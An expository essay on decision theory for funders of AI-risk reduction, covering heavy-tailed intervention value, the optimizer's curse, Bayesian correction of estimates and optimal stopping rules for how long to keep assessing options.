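# How long to search for better AI-risk interventions: heavy-tailed value and the optimizer's curse

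## Why do heavy tails and the optimizer's curse seem to give opposite advice about searching?

Funders, governments and researchers can try to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through many courses of action, or interventions, such as research programmes, policy campaigns and training schemes. An intervention's cost-effectiveness is the good it does per unit of money or labour spent. Nobody can observe this in advance, so a funder has to estimate it. Each estimate takes staff time and delays spending, and at some point the funder has to stop estimating and spend the money.

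Suppose a funder has assessed thirty ways of reducing AI risk and must decide whether to assess thirty more. The cost-effectiveness of such interventions may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are common enough to make up a large share of the total. That seems to favor continuing, because one of the next thirty could be far better than any assessed so far. But estimates of cost-effectiveness are also subject to the optimizer's curse, which means that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average). Since the top estimate on a longer list is likely to contain more error, the curse looks like a reason to stop.

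### The argument for continuing

1. Interventions differ enormously in cost-effectiveness.
2. The best lie far above the rest, so a few of them account for most of the good that the funder could do.
3. Thirty assessments have probably missed those few.
4. So the funder should keep looking, because the next thirty may include something worth many times the present leader.

The usual evidence for large differences comes from global health. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (80,000 Hours, 2023) reports that the best of about 100 interventions reviewed by the philosopher Toby Ord were around 50 times as cost-effective as the median. But *Effectiveness* (jefftk, 2015) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who objected that one set of estimated effects, presented by Eva Vivalt, was close to a normal distribution.

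A normal distribution, such as that of heights, has a light tail. Ben Kuhn points out in *Searching for outliers* that the tallest people are only a few feet above the average. Incomes have a heavy tail. By his figures, the median person lives on $2,500 a year and the top 1% on $45,000. His rule of thumb for a heavy tail is that the top few percent of outcomes are a large multiple of the median. He also gives a reason to expect heavy tails among interventions. The sum of many independent contributions tends towards a normal distribution, while the product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, which has a much heavier tail. The value of a safety research programme is plausibly such a product: the size of the problem, times the chance that the research succeeds, times the chance that AI developers use the result.

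The other common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value x falls as x to the power −α. A smaller α, called the tail index, means a heavier tail. With α = 2, options worth more than 2x are a quarter as common as options worth more than x, however large x is. In a normal distribution, by contrast, doubling the threshold from two to four standard deviations above the mean makes values that exceed it about 700 times rarer.

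In his talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) compares good opportunities to gold, in that a few places hold a great deal and many hold almost none. He argues that if most of the value lies in the top percentile, learning that an option is at the 90th percentile should lower the estimate of its value, because it could have been in the top percentile. This requires a very heavy tail. For a lognormal distribution, it holds only when the mean is more than about 27 times the median.

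If the thirty interventions assessed so far are a random sample, they probably don't include the very best. The chance that at least one of them comes from the top tenth of all interventions is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. For the top hundredth it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, about 26%, and assessing sixty raises it only to 45%. Assuming a random sample probably overstates the value of searching further, because a funder who began with the most promising candidates can expect less from the next thirty.

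Under the same assumption, there is an even chance that the best of all sixty is among the thirty the funder has yet to assess, whether the tail is heavy or light. The tail determines how much better that option is likely to be. Kuhn therefore thinks it is fine to take the best-looking of two or three apples in a shop, but unreasonable to choose a partner from the first two or three single people one meets.

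### The argument for stopping

1. Every estimate of cost-effectiveness contains some error.
2. Whoever picks the highest estimate tends to pick up favourable error along with real value.
3. The more options the funder assesses, the larger the favourable error at the top is likely to be.
4. So part of the improvement that a longer search appears to bring is false, and the funder may be paying for it.

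Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed how large it can be. They use "true value" to mean the expected value an analyst would calculate for an option with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate is what the analyst gets from a more limited study, such as one costing $50,000.

Their simplest case has three options, all with a true value of zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is too high by an average of 0.85. It falls below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. Someone who always chose the option with the highest estimate, and took that estimate at face value, would expect 0.85 on average but get an average of zero.

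The gap widens with the number of options, to 1.03 standard deviations with four, 1.54 with ten, 2.04 with thirty and 2.32 with sixty. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook that gives the figure for thirty as about two. If the funder's sixty interventions were all equally good, doubling the search from thirty to sixty would raise the top estimate by 0.28 standard deviations without raising the value of the chosen intervention. In Muehlhauser's own example, Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, faces a complex analysis in which an AI-risk intervention has astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser concludes that some scepticism would be justified.

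The optimizer's curse is worst when the options' true values are equal. As the true values move apart, the truly best option gets the highest estimate more often, and the error in that estimate is then closer to averaging zero. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the truly best option 73% of the time, and it exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, traced the mistake to an error in their simulation. The corrected figures show the curse shrinking much more slowly than the original ones did. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the average excess is still 0.21.

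Shared errors weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler give the example of several strategies for one research project, all evaluated with the same guess at the chance of technical success. Something similar probably applies to AI risk. If every estimate on the funder's list depends in the same way on one guess about how likely a catastrophe is, a mistake in that guess raises or lowers them together and doesn't change which option ranks first.

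The curse does not require normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, let s be the option with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

V_s − μ_s ≥ V_s − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left-hand inequality holds because μ_b ≥ μ_s, and the right-hand one holds because V_s ≥ V_b. Since the estimate of b is unbiased, V_b − μ_b averages zero. The overestimate of the selected option, V_s − μ_s, therefore averages at least zero.

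Harrison and March described the effect in 1984, before it was called the optimizer's curse. They wrote about "postdecision surprise", the gap between what an option delivers and what its estimate promised. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* also cites a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding, where a closely related effect is called the winner's curse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu worked on the problem independently and published a paper on it in 2007, which almost nobody cited. He adds a caution about the word "curse". The problem, he writes, is that a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will yield is too optimistic, "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions".

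### Correcting the estimates

The curse is a close relative of regression to the mean, the tendency of the true value behind an extreme estimate to lie nearer the average. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to allow for this before choosing. The analyst starts from a prior, the distribution of true values that she expects before assessing any particular option, and combines it with the estimate by Bayes' rule. The result is the corrected value: the expected true value of the option, given its estimate and the prior. If values and errors are both normal,

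corrected value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors / standard deviation of true values)²)

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), tested this on thirty simulated interventions. Their true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50. The weight w is then 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives, or 25%, too high. After the correction, overestimates and underestimates of the top option were equally common. The correction multiplied every estimate by 0.8, so the ranking didn't change. The top-ranked intervention was actually the best in a narrow majority of runs, and it was still the best one to pick.

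Rankings do change when some estimates are noisier than others. In a further simulation, titotal gave fifteen of the thirty interventions errors four times as large, which lowers their weight to 0.2. On average, the highest noisy estimate is then about 388 lives and the highest precise one about 194, but the corrected values are 78 and 155. The highest raw estimate belonged to a noisy intervention in 93% of runs, and ignoring the noisy interventions saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing by raw estimate. This result depends on the assumption that both kinds vary equally in true value. If the noisy interventions also varied more in true value, they would deserve a larger weight, but outside a simulation nobody can see the true values needed to calculate it.

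### Two different questions

How far an estimate is from the truth and how good a choice it leads to are separate matters. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on picking the best treatment from a randomised experiment, separate them with an identity that uses the same quantities as Ben-Haim's proof:

(V_s − μ_s) − (V_s − μ_b) = μ_b − μ_s

The right-hand side is regret, the value the funder loses by not choosing the best option. It depends only on which option she chooses, not on her estimate of its value. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 can therefore remove the overestimate on average without changing regret.

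What the funder would gain from thirty more assessments is the rise in μ_s, the true value of the option that she ends up choosing. Since μ_s equals μ_b minus regret,

real gain = rise in the value of the best option on the list − rise in regret

The argument for continuing to search is about how much the next find could raise the value of the best option on the list. On its own, this argument assumes that the funder will recognise the best option when she sees it. Cotton-Barratt says explicitly that she may not, because altruistic opportunities, unlike literal gold, are not easy to recognise once found.

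The argument for stopping concerns how much to trust V_s. It shows that the rise in the top estimate will usually overstate the real gain, but the real gain can still be large. Error harms the funder only when it leads her to choose a worse option than she could have had, or to set a budget based on results that never arrive.

All the premises on both lists can therefore be true at once. None of the apparent gain from searching is real if the sixty interventions are equally good, and all of it is real if the funder can measure value exactly. Between those cases, how much of the gain is real depends on how widely the true values spread compared with the errors, and on the shape of both distributions.

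Neither argument includes the cost of searching. Thirty more assessments take staff time and delay the spending, and the delay may matter more. Kuhn observes that jobs and relationships improve as people put time into them, so at some point it is better to stop looking. The same may well be true of a research programme. A funder should stop searching when the costs exceed her expected real gain, even if she is right that the tail is very heavy. When she can measure each option exactly, the comparison reduces to a single threshold, the reservation value, at which the expected gain from one more candidate equals the cost of assessing it.

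## How long is it worth searching when each option's value can be measured exactly?

Suppose the funder can learn an intervention's true value by paying a fixed cost, c, to assess it. Before that, she knows only how values are distributed across interventions. She can assess as many as she likes, one at a time, and will fund only the best one she finds. Economists studied this problem in the 1970s with job seekers and shoppers in mind, and its solution is simple enough to work out by hand.

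### The reservation value

Call the best value found so far y and the value of the next intervention X. If X is lower than y, the funder gains nothing from having assessed it. If X is higher, she gains X − y. Her expected gain is therefore E[max(X − y, 0)], where E stands for the average over all the values X might take. It shrinks as y rises, because a better leader is harder to beat. At the reservation value, R, it has shrunk to the cost of one assessment:

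c = E[max(X − R, 0)]

The funder should keep searching while her best option is worth less than R, and fund the first one that reaches it.

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, derived this equation for an unemployed worker who pays c for each job offer. Let p be the chance that an offer reaches R. The worker then needs 1/p offers on average, at a total cost of c/p, and the offer he finally accepts is worth E[X | X ≥ R], the average of all offers of at least R. An offer of exactly R should leave him indifferent between accepting it and searching on, so

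R = E[X | X ≥ R] − c/p

Multiplying by p and rearranging gives c = p × (E[X | X ≥ R] − R), which is the first equation. R is therefore also the average value of the whole search after subtracting its cost.

The equation doesn't include past spending. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, explains that a searcher who continues has already paid for her earlier draws and faces the same problem as she did at the start. A funder who has assessed 300 interventions without reaching R should continue if there are more to assess, just as she would after three. She shouldn't stop because the search has been expensive, or continue to justify the expense. The chapter also shows that the rule is the same whether or not she can return to options she passed over. Since R never changes, she would want to return to one only if the list ran out.

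In practice the funder knows something about the interventions before assessing them and starts with the most promising, whereas so far they have all looked alike to her. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives each option its own reservation value, which depends only on that option's cost, delay and distribution of values. The searcher examines the option with the highest reservation value first. She stops once her best find exceeds the reservation value of every unexamined option, so the value she needs in order to stop falls as she works down the list.

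The best option to try first may not be the one with the highest average value. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and will save 240 with a probability of 20% and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But the reservation values (R) are 55.8 for alpha and 58.0 for omega, so the firm should begin with omega. If omega fails, the firm can still develop alpha. Starting with omega is worth only slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 against 55.9), but the reasoning applies beyond this example. Only outcomes above R enter the equation, so how bad the others are doesn't matter. Weitzman concludes that options with a low probability of a high payoff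 "should be prime candidates for early investigation".

He also warns that the rule depends on its assumptions more than one might suppose. A firm that could develop only one of the two technologies should choose alpha, and the rule fails more generally when the searcher can examine only some of the options, as is common for a funder with a small staff. The model also assumes that options are examined one at a time and that examining one reveals nothing about the others.

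### How quickly the best option improves

How long to search depends on how much better the next find could be. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats new ideas as draws from a distribution. It proves that, for any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/n after n draws, apart from random variation. The best of n draws therefore lies near the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n.

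For a Pareto distribution with a minimum value of 1, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α). Setting this equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/α). For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by x standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), which gives x = √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The normal formula overestimates the best value when there are few options. With thirty options, it gives 2.6, but the expected maximum is 2.04.

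| Options assessed | Normal: average best, in standard deviations above the mean | Pareto, α = 3: average best | Pareto, α = 2: average best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 5.3 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 29 | 177 |

The Pareto averages grow at the same rate as n^(1/α) but are larger by a roughly constant factor, because an occasional enormous draw pulls them up. Doubling the list multiplies the average value of the best option by about 1.41 at α = 2 and 1.26 at α = 3, however long the list already is. Under a normal distribution, lengthening the list from 1,000 to 10,000 options adds only 0.6 standard deviations to that average.

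A lognormal distribution falls between the two. If the logarithm of value has a standard deviation of one, doubling the list from 30 options to 60 raises the typical value of the best option by about 32%, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it by only about 18%.

### A fixed price for each assessment

For a Pareto distribution, a new draw beats a leader worth y with probability y^(−α). When it does, it wins by an average of y/(α − 1). A better leader is therefore harder to beat, but whatever beats it does so by more. Multiplying the probability by the margin gives the expected gain, and setting that equal to c gives

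R = [1 / (c(α − 1))]^(1/(α − 1))

The search then takes R^α assessments on average.

Suppose c = 0.01, meaning an assessment costs a hundredth of what the least valuable intervention is worth. At α = 2, R is 100 and the search takes 10,000 assessments on average. If the best intervention found so far is worth 100, the next one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beating it, and the average margin when it does is 100. The expected gain from one more assessment is therefore 0.01, which equals c. At α = 3, R is the square root of 50, or about 7.1, and the search takes about 354 assessments. For a normal distribution with the same mean (1.5) and standard deviation (0.87) as the α = 3 Pareto, R is about 3.1 and the search takes about 34.

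After assessing thirty interventions, a funder has about a 60% chance of having found one good enough to stop for if values are normally distributed, 8% if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3, and 0.3% if they follow one with α = 2. At α = 2, she will almost certainly assess everything on any list of realistic length.

The standard proof that a best stopping rule exists doesn't cover the calculation for α = 2, because it requires finite variance and a Pareto distribution with that tail has infinite variance. *Applications. Markov Models* reports a partial remedy, a 1970 result by Robbins that the reservation rule is still the best of all rules that keep the expected loss finite. Capping an intervention's value removes the problem entirely and changes the answer only moderately. If any value above 1,000 counts as 1,000, R falls from 100 to 91 and the average search falls from 10,000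 assessments to about 8,300.

### When search uses up the money for the winner

A fixed price makes sense if the winner will receive a grant of a set size and the assessments come out of other money. Many funders have one budget for both. Let B be that budget and let c now be the price of an assessment in money. After n assessments the funder has B − cn left to spend on the best option, whose cost-effectiveness grows as n^(1/α). She wants to maximise

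(B − cn) × n^(1/α)

One more assessment takes c away from the winner, which costs c × n^(1/α) in good done. It also raises the winner's cost-effectiveness by (1/α) × n^(1/α − 1) on every unit of money that remains. At the best n these are equal:

c × n^(1/α) = (B − cn) × (1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

Dividing both sides by n^(1/α − 1) leaves cn = (B − cn)/α, and therefore

cn = B / (α + 1)

The funder should spend a third of her budget on search at α = 2 and a quarter at α = 3. The price of an assessment affects how many she can buy, but not the share she should spend. With $10 million and assessments at $10,000 each, she would buy 333 at α = 2 and 250 at α = 3.

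The formula also works for a lognormal distribution if 1/α stands for the percentage rise in the best option's value when the list grows by one per cent. That rise gets smaller as the list gets longer, so the search share depends on the size of the budget. If the logarithm of value has a standard deviation of one, the search share is about a quarter for a budget that would buy a few hundred assessments and about a fifth for one that would buy 50,000.

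Going from α = 3 to α = 2 thus lengthens the search by a third in this model, whereas it multiplies the length by 28 when each assessment subtracts a fixed amount of value. The increase is so much larger there because an assessment subtracts only 0.01 whether the best option so far is worth 1 or 100, so the prospect of a huge find can justify almost any number of assessments. Under a shared budget, spending $10,000 on another assessment leaves $10,000 less for the best option so far. The better that option is, the more good is lost by searching further and the less likely the search is to find something better.

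Weitzman's model provides a check on this explanation because it includes the loss from delay. Suppose assessments are free, but each one delays funding and so reduces the value of the funder's final choice by 1%. The loss from searching is again proportional to the value of the best option found so far. The average search then takes 99 assessments at α = 2, about twice the roughly 50 it takes at α = 3.

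The two models differ much less in the share of resources that search uses. At a fixed price, the funder with α = 2 spends an average of 100 on search to find an intervention worth an average of 200. With α = 3, she spends 3.5 to find one worth 10.6. In general, search costs 1/α of the value it finds, which is close to the 1/(α + 1) share under a fixed budget. But a heavier tail also increases the total when the price is fixed, which cannot happen when the budget is fixed.

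Fixing the number of assessments in advance is also slightly wasteful, since a funder who finds something exceptional early should stop. At α = 2, she should continue as long as her best option so far is worth less than √(b/c − 1), where b is the money she has left. In the $10 million example, this threshold starts at about 32 and falls to about 22 when half the money is gone. The chance that she is still searching after spending a share s of the budget is roughly e^(−s/(1 − s)). Averaging this chance over all s gives an expected search share of 40%, compared with the third that is best when she must fix the number in advance. Depending on her luck, the actual share can range from almost nothing to well over a third.

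### Searching without knowing the distribution

All of these results assume that the funder knows α. McCall pointed out that a worker who is too optimistic about the distribution of wages will search for too long, and one who is too pessimistic will stop too soon. With heavy tails and a fixed price per assessment, the resulting losses can be enormous. Suppose the funder believes that α is 2 when it is really 3, and never changes her mind. She will hold out for an option worth at least 100, which takes a million assessments on average. At 0.01 each they cost 10,000, and the option she funds is worth about 150. If she believes that α is 3 when it is really 2, she accepts the first option worth at least 7.1, after about fifty assessments on average, and her expected net value is 13.6 instead of 100. Under a shared budget, confusing α = 2 with α = 3 loses her only 2 or 3% of the good she could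 have done, because the best shares of the budget to spend on searching, a third and a quarter, are close.

In practice the funder would revise her beliefs as the results came in. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, thought it "absurd" to suppose that shoppers know the distribution of prices, and studied a shopper who starts with a prior over possible distributions and updates it with each price she sees. As she meets more high prices, she generally becomes willing to accept prices she would have refused earlier, and after some finite number of shops she will accept any price. On this account, the funder holding out for 100 would lower her standards long before the millionth assessment.

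McCall sketched a similar model and wrote that the best policy has essentially the same form, with a critical value that separates acceptable offers from unacceptable ones. But when the searcher learns from the offers she sees, the critical value depends on the latest offer. Rothschild found that she may therefore accept one option but reject a better one. Suppose a funder is exploring a new field where each assessment costs 1. Either every intervention is worth 1 or 2, or 90% are worth 3 and 10% are worth 100. If the first one she assesses is worth 2, she knows she can't do better and stops. If it is worth 3, the next has a 10% chance of being worth 100, so she should go on.

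Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, divide the change in the expected gain from one more draw into two effects. The fallback-value effect can only lower the expected gain or leave it unchanged, because the best option found so far never gets worse. The learning effect can raise or lower it, and if it raises the gain enough, a search that had stopped being worthwhile can become worthwhile again.

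This can happen with heavy tails even when the new find isn't an improvement. Suppose the funder's best option is worth 8, each assessment costs 0.01, and she thinks it 99% likely that α is 3 and 1% likely that it is 2. Her expected gain from one more draw is 0.0090, so she would stop under the simple rule. If she instead assesses another intervention and finds it worth 7, the probability that α is 2 rises to 4.5%, because values that high are much more common at α = 2. Her expected gain from another draw is then 0.0131, enough to continue. The simple rule leaves out the value of learning about α, so it can make her stop too early.

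The rule still holds under some kinds of learning. Rothschild proved that the reservation property holds under a Dirichlet prior, which treats each possible value as a separate category. Finding an option worth 3 then makes further 3s seem more likely and every other value, including 100, less likely. This prior is poorly suited to learning about a tail, since one very good intervention is usually some evidence that better ones exist. Lehrer and Li list a normal distribution with an unknown mean among the cases where the simple rule's usual justification fails.

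Their own result is that the simple rule is again optimal, under mild conditions, if the funder learns an intervention's exact value only when it beats her leader, and otherwise learns only that it fell short. In the example above, she would learn that the new intervention was worth no more than 8, which slightly lowers the probability of α = 2. A funder who screens candidates against her current leader and studies only those that pass is in roughly this position. She shouldn't discard information to get there, because that would make the best policy easier to calculate without making the search more valuable.

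The options may also come from several sources, such as research programmes and policy campaigns, and the searcher must then learn a separate distribution for each. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that, for a large class of learning rules, reservation values still determine what to examine next and when to stop. Lehrer and Li note that the 2001 version of this result requires each source's reservation value to fall as the search goes on. That condition would fail if a funder's first policy campaign turned out unexpectedly well and the funder then expected more from the others.

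*Robust Sequential Search* (2020) proves that a searcher with no prior can secure at least a quarter of the payoff she could expect if she knew the distribution, provided her fallback option is valuable enough. She does this by stopping with the same fixed probability after every draw. If the delay from each draw reduces the payoff by 1%, that probability must be about 1% and the fallback must be worth about 200 times the cost of a draw.

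The funder with thirty assessments has only a little evidence about the tail. If values follow a Pareto distribution exactly, the standard error of the usual estimate of α is α/√30, so an estimate of 2.5 would be compatible with values from about 1.6 to 3.4. With a fixed price of 0.01 per assessment, the best search would take about 200 assessments on average if α is 3.4 and about 840,000 if it is 1.6. With a shared budget, the best share to spend on search would be 23% if α is 3.4 and 38% if it is 1.6.

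## How much of the gain from searching survives estimation error?

When assessments contain errors, the funder may pick an intervention that ranked above a better one by luck. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, her loss is easy to calculate.

### The best of n noisy estimates

Suppose the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The variance of the estimates is then τ² + σ². Reliability is the share of this variance that comes from real differences in value:

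h² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is the same number as the weight w in Smith and Winkler's correction. Write Eₙ for the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (2.04 for thirty draws, 2.32 for sixty). For the option with the highest of n estimates, the averages are

apparent value = m + Eₙ√(τ² + σ²)

true value = m + h²Eₙ√(τ² + σ²)

overstatement = (1 − h²)Eₙ√(τ² + σ²)

Simulations of charities by titotal provide a check on the formulas. With his mean of zero, τ of 100 lives saved per million dollars and σ of 50, the formulas put the highest of thirty estimates 46 lives, or 25%, too high, close to his result. In later simulations, he reported that the top-ranked charity actually saved 181 lives when σ was 50 and 85 when it was 200, while the formulas give 183 and 91. At the larger error, a median over a thousand runs has a standard error of about 4 lives, so the 6-life gap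 could be chance.

The table uses the same τ and m, with all values in lives per million dollars.

| σ | h² | Best of 30: apparent value | Best of 30: true value | Apparent gain from 30 more | Real gain from 30 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 228 | 183 | 31 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 289 | 144 | 39 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 457 | 91 | 62 | 12 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 842 | 50 | 114 | 7 |

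In this model, the real share of the apparent gain from a longer search is exactly h². At σ = 200, doubling the list raises the top estimate by 62 lives, of which 12 are real. The top estimate rises fastest when the real gain is smallest, so a funder who judged her search by that rise would be misled.

Although four fifths of the apparent gain from the second thirty assessments is false, the funder with σ = 200 still gets 45% of the 28 lives she would gain if she could measure value exactly. In general, she gets a fraction h of the gain possible with exact measurement, where h is the square root of the reliability.

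### Correcting both sides of the comparison

The expected gain from one more candidate is still E[max(X − y, 0)], but X and y must now be corrected values. At σ = 200, the leader after thirty assessments has an average estimate of 457 and a corrected value of 91. The correction multiplies each estimate by 0.2, so a new candidate's corrected value has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 45. The expected gain from assessing it is 0.34 lives.

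If the funder corrects neither the leader's estimate nor the newcomer's, she calculates a gain of 1.7 lives, which is five times too high. If she corrects only the leader's, she calculates a gain of 51 lives, which is 150 times too high, because about a third of newcomers will have raw estimates above 91.

It is easy to correct only the leading estimate by mistake. Suppose the funder studies her leading idea closely, finds errors in the original analysis and lowers its estimate from 457 to 91. She then hears of a new idea with a first estimate of 200, which nobody has yet checked for errors. The new idea seems twice as good, but its corrected value is 40. As titotal points out, further scrutiny tends to lower top estimates by itself, so any correction has to allow for how much scrutiny has already lowered each estimate.

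To see how much good we lose from each mistake, suppose the winner receives $1 million and each assessment uses resources that could otherwise do as much good as saving one life. The number of candidates is unlimited, and σ is 200.

| What the funder corrects | Raw estimate at which she stops | Average number of assessments | True value of her choice | Value minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
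| Leader and newcomers | 361 | 19 | 91 | 72 |
| Neither | 499 | 78 | 115 | 37 |
| Newcomers only | 72 | 2.7 | 45 | 43 |
| Leader only | 2,495 | practically endless | – | – |

The funder who corrects neither the estimates for new ideas nor the one for her current favourite searches four times too long and ends up with about half the net good. The funder who corrects only the estimates for new ideas stops almost at once, because she distrusts every new idea but not her favourite. The funder who corrects only her favourite's estimate keeps searching until she sees an estimate eleven standard deviations above the mean. If each funder could measure value exactly, the best search would take 38 assessments on average. Estimation error should therefore shorten the search, but a funder who ignores it searches for longer.

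The funder may also correct only one side in a less obvious way, if she corrects her estimate of the leader but then uses the spread of true values, 100, to estimate how good the next candidate might be. This gives a gain of 9.8 lives, which would be right if she could measure the newcomer exactly, but with her actual methods she will often fail to recognise a better option when she assesses one.

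All of this assumes a fixed price per assessment. If the assessments and the grant come out of one budget, correcting for estimation error may not change how long the funder should search. When the prior mean is zero, the correction multiplies the value of the best option by h² however many interventions she assesses, so the best length of search stays the same. With a budget that would pay for 1,000 assessments, she should spend about 12% of it on search whatever σ is. If the average intervention is worth 100 lives instead of nothing, the correction does change the best length, because it shrinks the differences between interventions but not the average. At σ = 200, she should then spend about 7% of the budget on search, whereas the uncorrected estimates would lead her to spend 11%.

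### Does a longer list need a larger correction?

A winner picked from sixty candidates needs more scepticism than one picked from thirty, and the formula already accounts for this. The top estimate on the longer list is higher, so applying the same weight of 0.2 reduces it by more, 415 lives on average instead of 365.

If the funder corrects her estimates with the right prior, she doesn't need to penalize them further for coming from a longer list. Interventions with an estimate of 457 have true values that average 91, whether they came from short lists or long ones. A long list is more likely to contain such an estimate, but the other candidates' estimates give no information about the value of the intervention that has it if errors and values are independent and the funder already knows the prior. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation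 that an unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, whereas a corrected value is right on average for a given estimate. The funder needs the corrected value because she knows the estimates, not the true values, when she chooses.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for experiments at Meta, where teams launch a product change if its estimated effect passes a threshold. Counting only the changes that pass divides both the joint probability of a true value and its estimate and the overall probability of that estimate by the chance of passing. The distribution of true values given the estimate is the ratio of these two probabilities, so it doesn't change.

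The proof requires that the value and the estimate are drawn together, as when each experiment tests a different change. Mudd and colleagues contrast this with a team that tests a single change many times and judges its effect by only the successful tests. Those estimates need a further adjustment. A funder would make the same mistake if she commissioned five independent assessments of every intervention and kept only the highest for each. At σ = 200, this adds 233 lives to the average estimate, and 47 of them would remain after multiplying by 0.2.

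Selection can also make the correction too severe. In one of their simulations, changes had to pass on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analyst corrected the effect on revenue as if changes had been selected on revenue alone. The more closely the true effects on the two measures were correlated, the more the standard correction overshot. The same would happen to a funder who shortlists only interventions with strong teams, if strong teams tend to produce better results. Her prior should then describe interventions with strong teams, not interventions in general.

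If the prior is wrong, the corrected value of the best option is biased, and the bias grows with the length of the list. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that corrected values are right on average only if the analyst's prior matches the real distribution, and that analysts' priors will generally be too wide. Suppose the funder thinks τ is 200 when it is 100. With σ = 200, she uses a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2 and values the best of thirty options at 228 lives, which is 137 too many. With sixty options, she overvalues the best by 156 lives.

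### Pessimism, portfolios and shared errors

A cruder remedy is to lower every estimate by the same amount. Titotal tried this with thirty options and σ = 200, and found that subtracting about 350 lives from each estimate made the top one right on average. The formula gives 365. This subtraction left about 95% of the charities underestimated, in a model where even the best charity saves only about 200 lives.

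The right deduction also grows with the length of the list, from 151 lives for three options to 415 for sixty. Deducting the same amount from every estimate changes neither the ranking nor the gap between the leading option and a new one. It can therefore stop the funder from promising too much, but it can't help her choose an option or decide whether to assess another.

Titotal also split the money equally among several top-ranked charities. This reduced both the overstatement and the good done. By the formulas, the top three of thirty charities have an average estimate of 374 lives and an average true value of 75, compared with 457 and 91 for the top one. In both cases the estimate is five times the true value, so splitting the money does not change the proportional error.

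He did find that a small portfolio helped when one charity's estimate was ten times as uncertain as the others and nobody knew which. Spreading the money gave some to charities that the uncertain one had displaced from the top of the ranking. But when he varied the error standard deviation evenly from 1 to 200, picking the single top charity was again better. A funder may still need a portfolio if her top choice can't use all the money.

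To model shared errors, titotal made each charity's error a weighted average of an error common to all of them and one of its own. As the weight on the common error rose, the overstatement fell and the chosen charity did more good. Only the charity's own error can change the ranking, so equal weights at σ = 200 have the same effect as independent errors of 100. In the table above, that raises the true value of the charity ranked first of thirty from 91 to 144. When he made the true values more alike instead, the benefit of ranking disappeared because the charities differed less and less.

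Shared errors cancel only when the funder compares options that share them. If every AI-risk estimate uses a probability of catastrophe that is twice the right figure, AI-risk interventions will all look twice as good as they should relative to malaria nets. If each assessment has a fixed price, the funder will also search too long, because the expected gain from assessing another AI-risk candidate will look twice as large as it is. If the assessments and the grant share a budget, the factor of two cancels and doesn't affect how long to search.

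### Where does the prior come from?

Christian Smith, who was for a time mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, doubts that most funders can make this correction. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay on the website Coverage Critic, he grants that it may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on both what it expected and what it achieved. Funders of novel causes have hardly any such data. Smith calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for a method that would solve a hard problem but requires something people usually lack. He also objects to treating every outcome as equally likely when data are missing, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". When he tries to estimate the chance that whole-brain emulation arrives in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100,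 and settles on 1 in 1,000.

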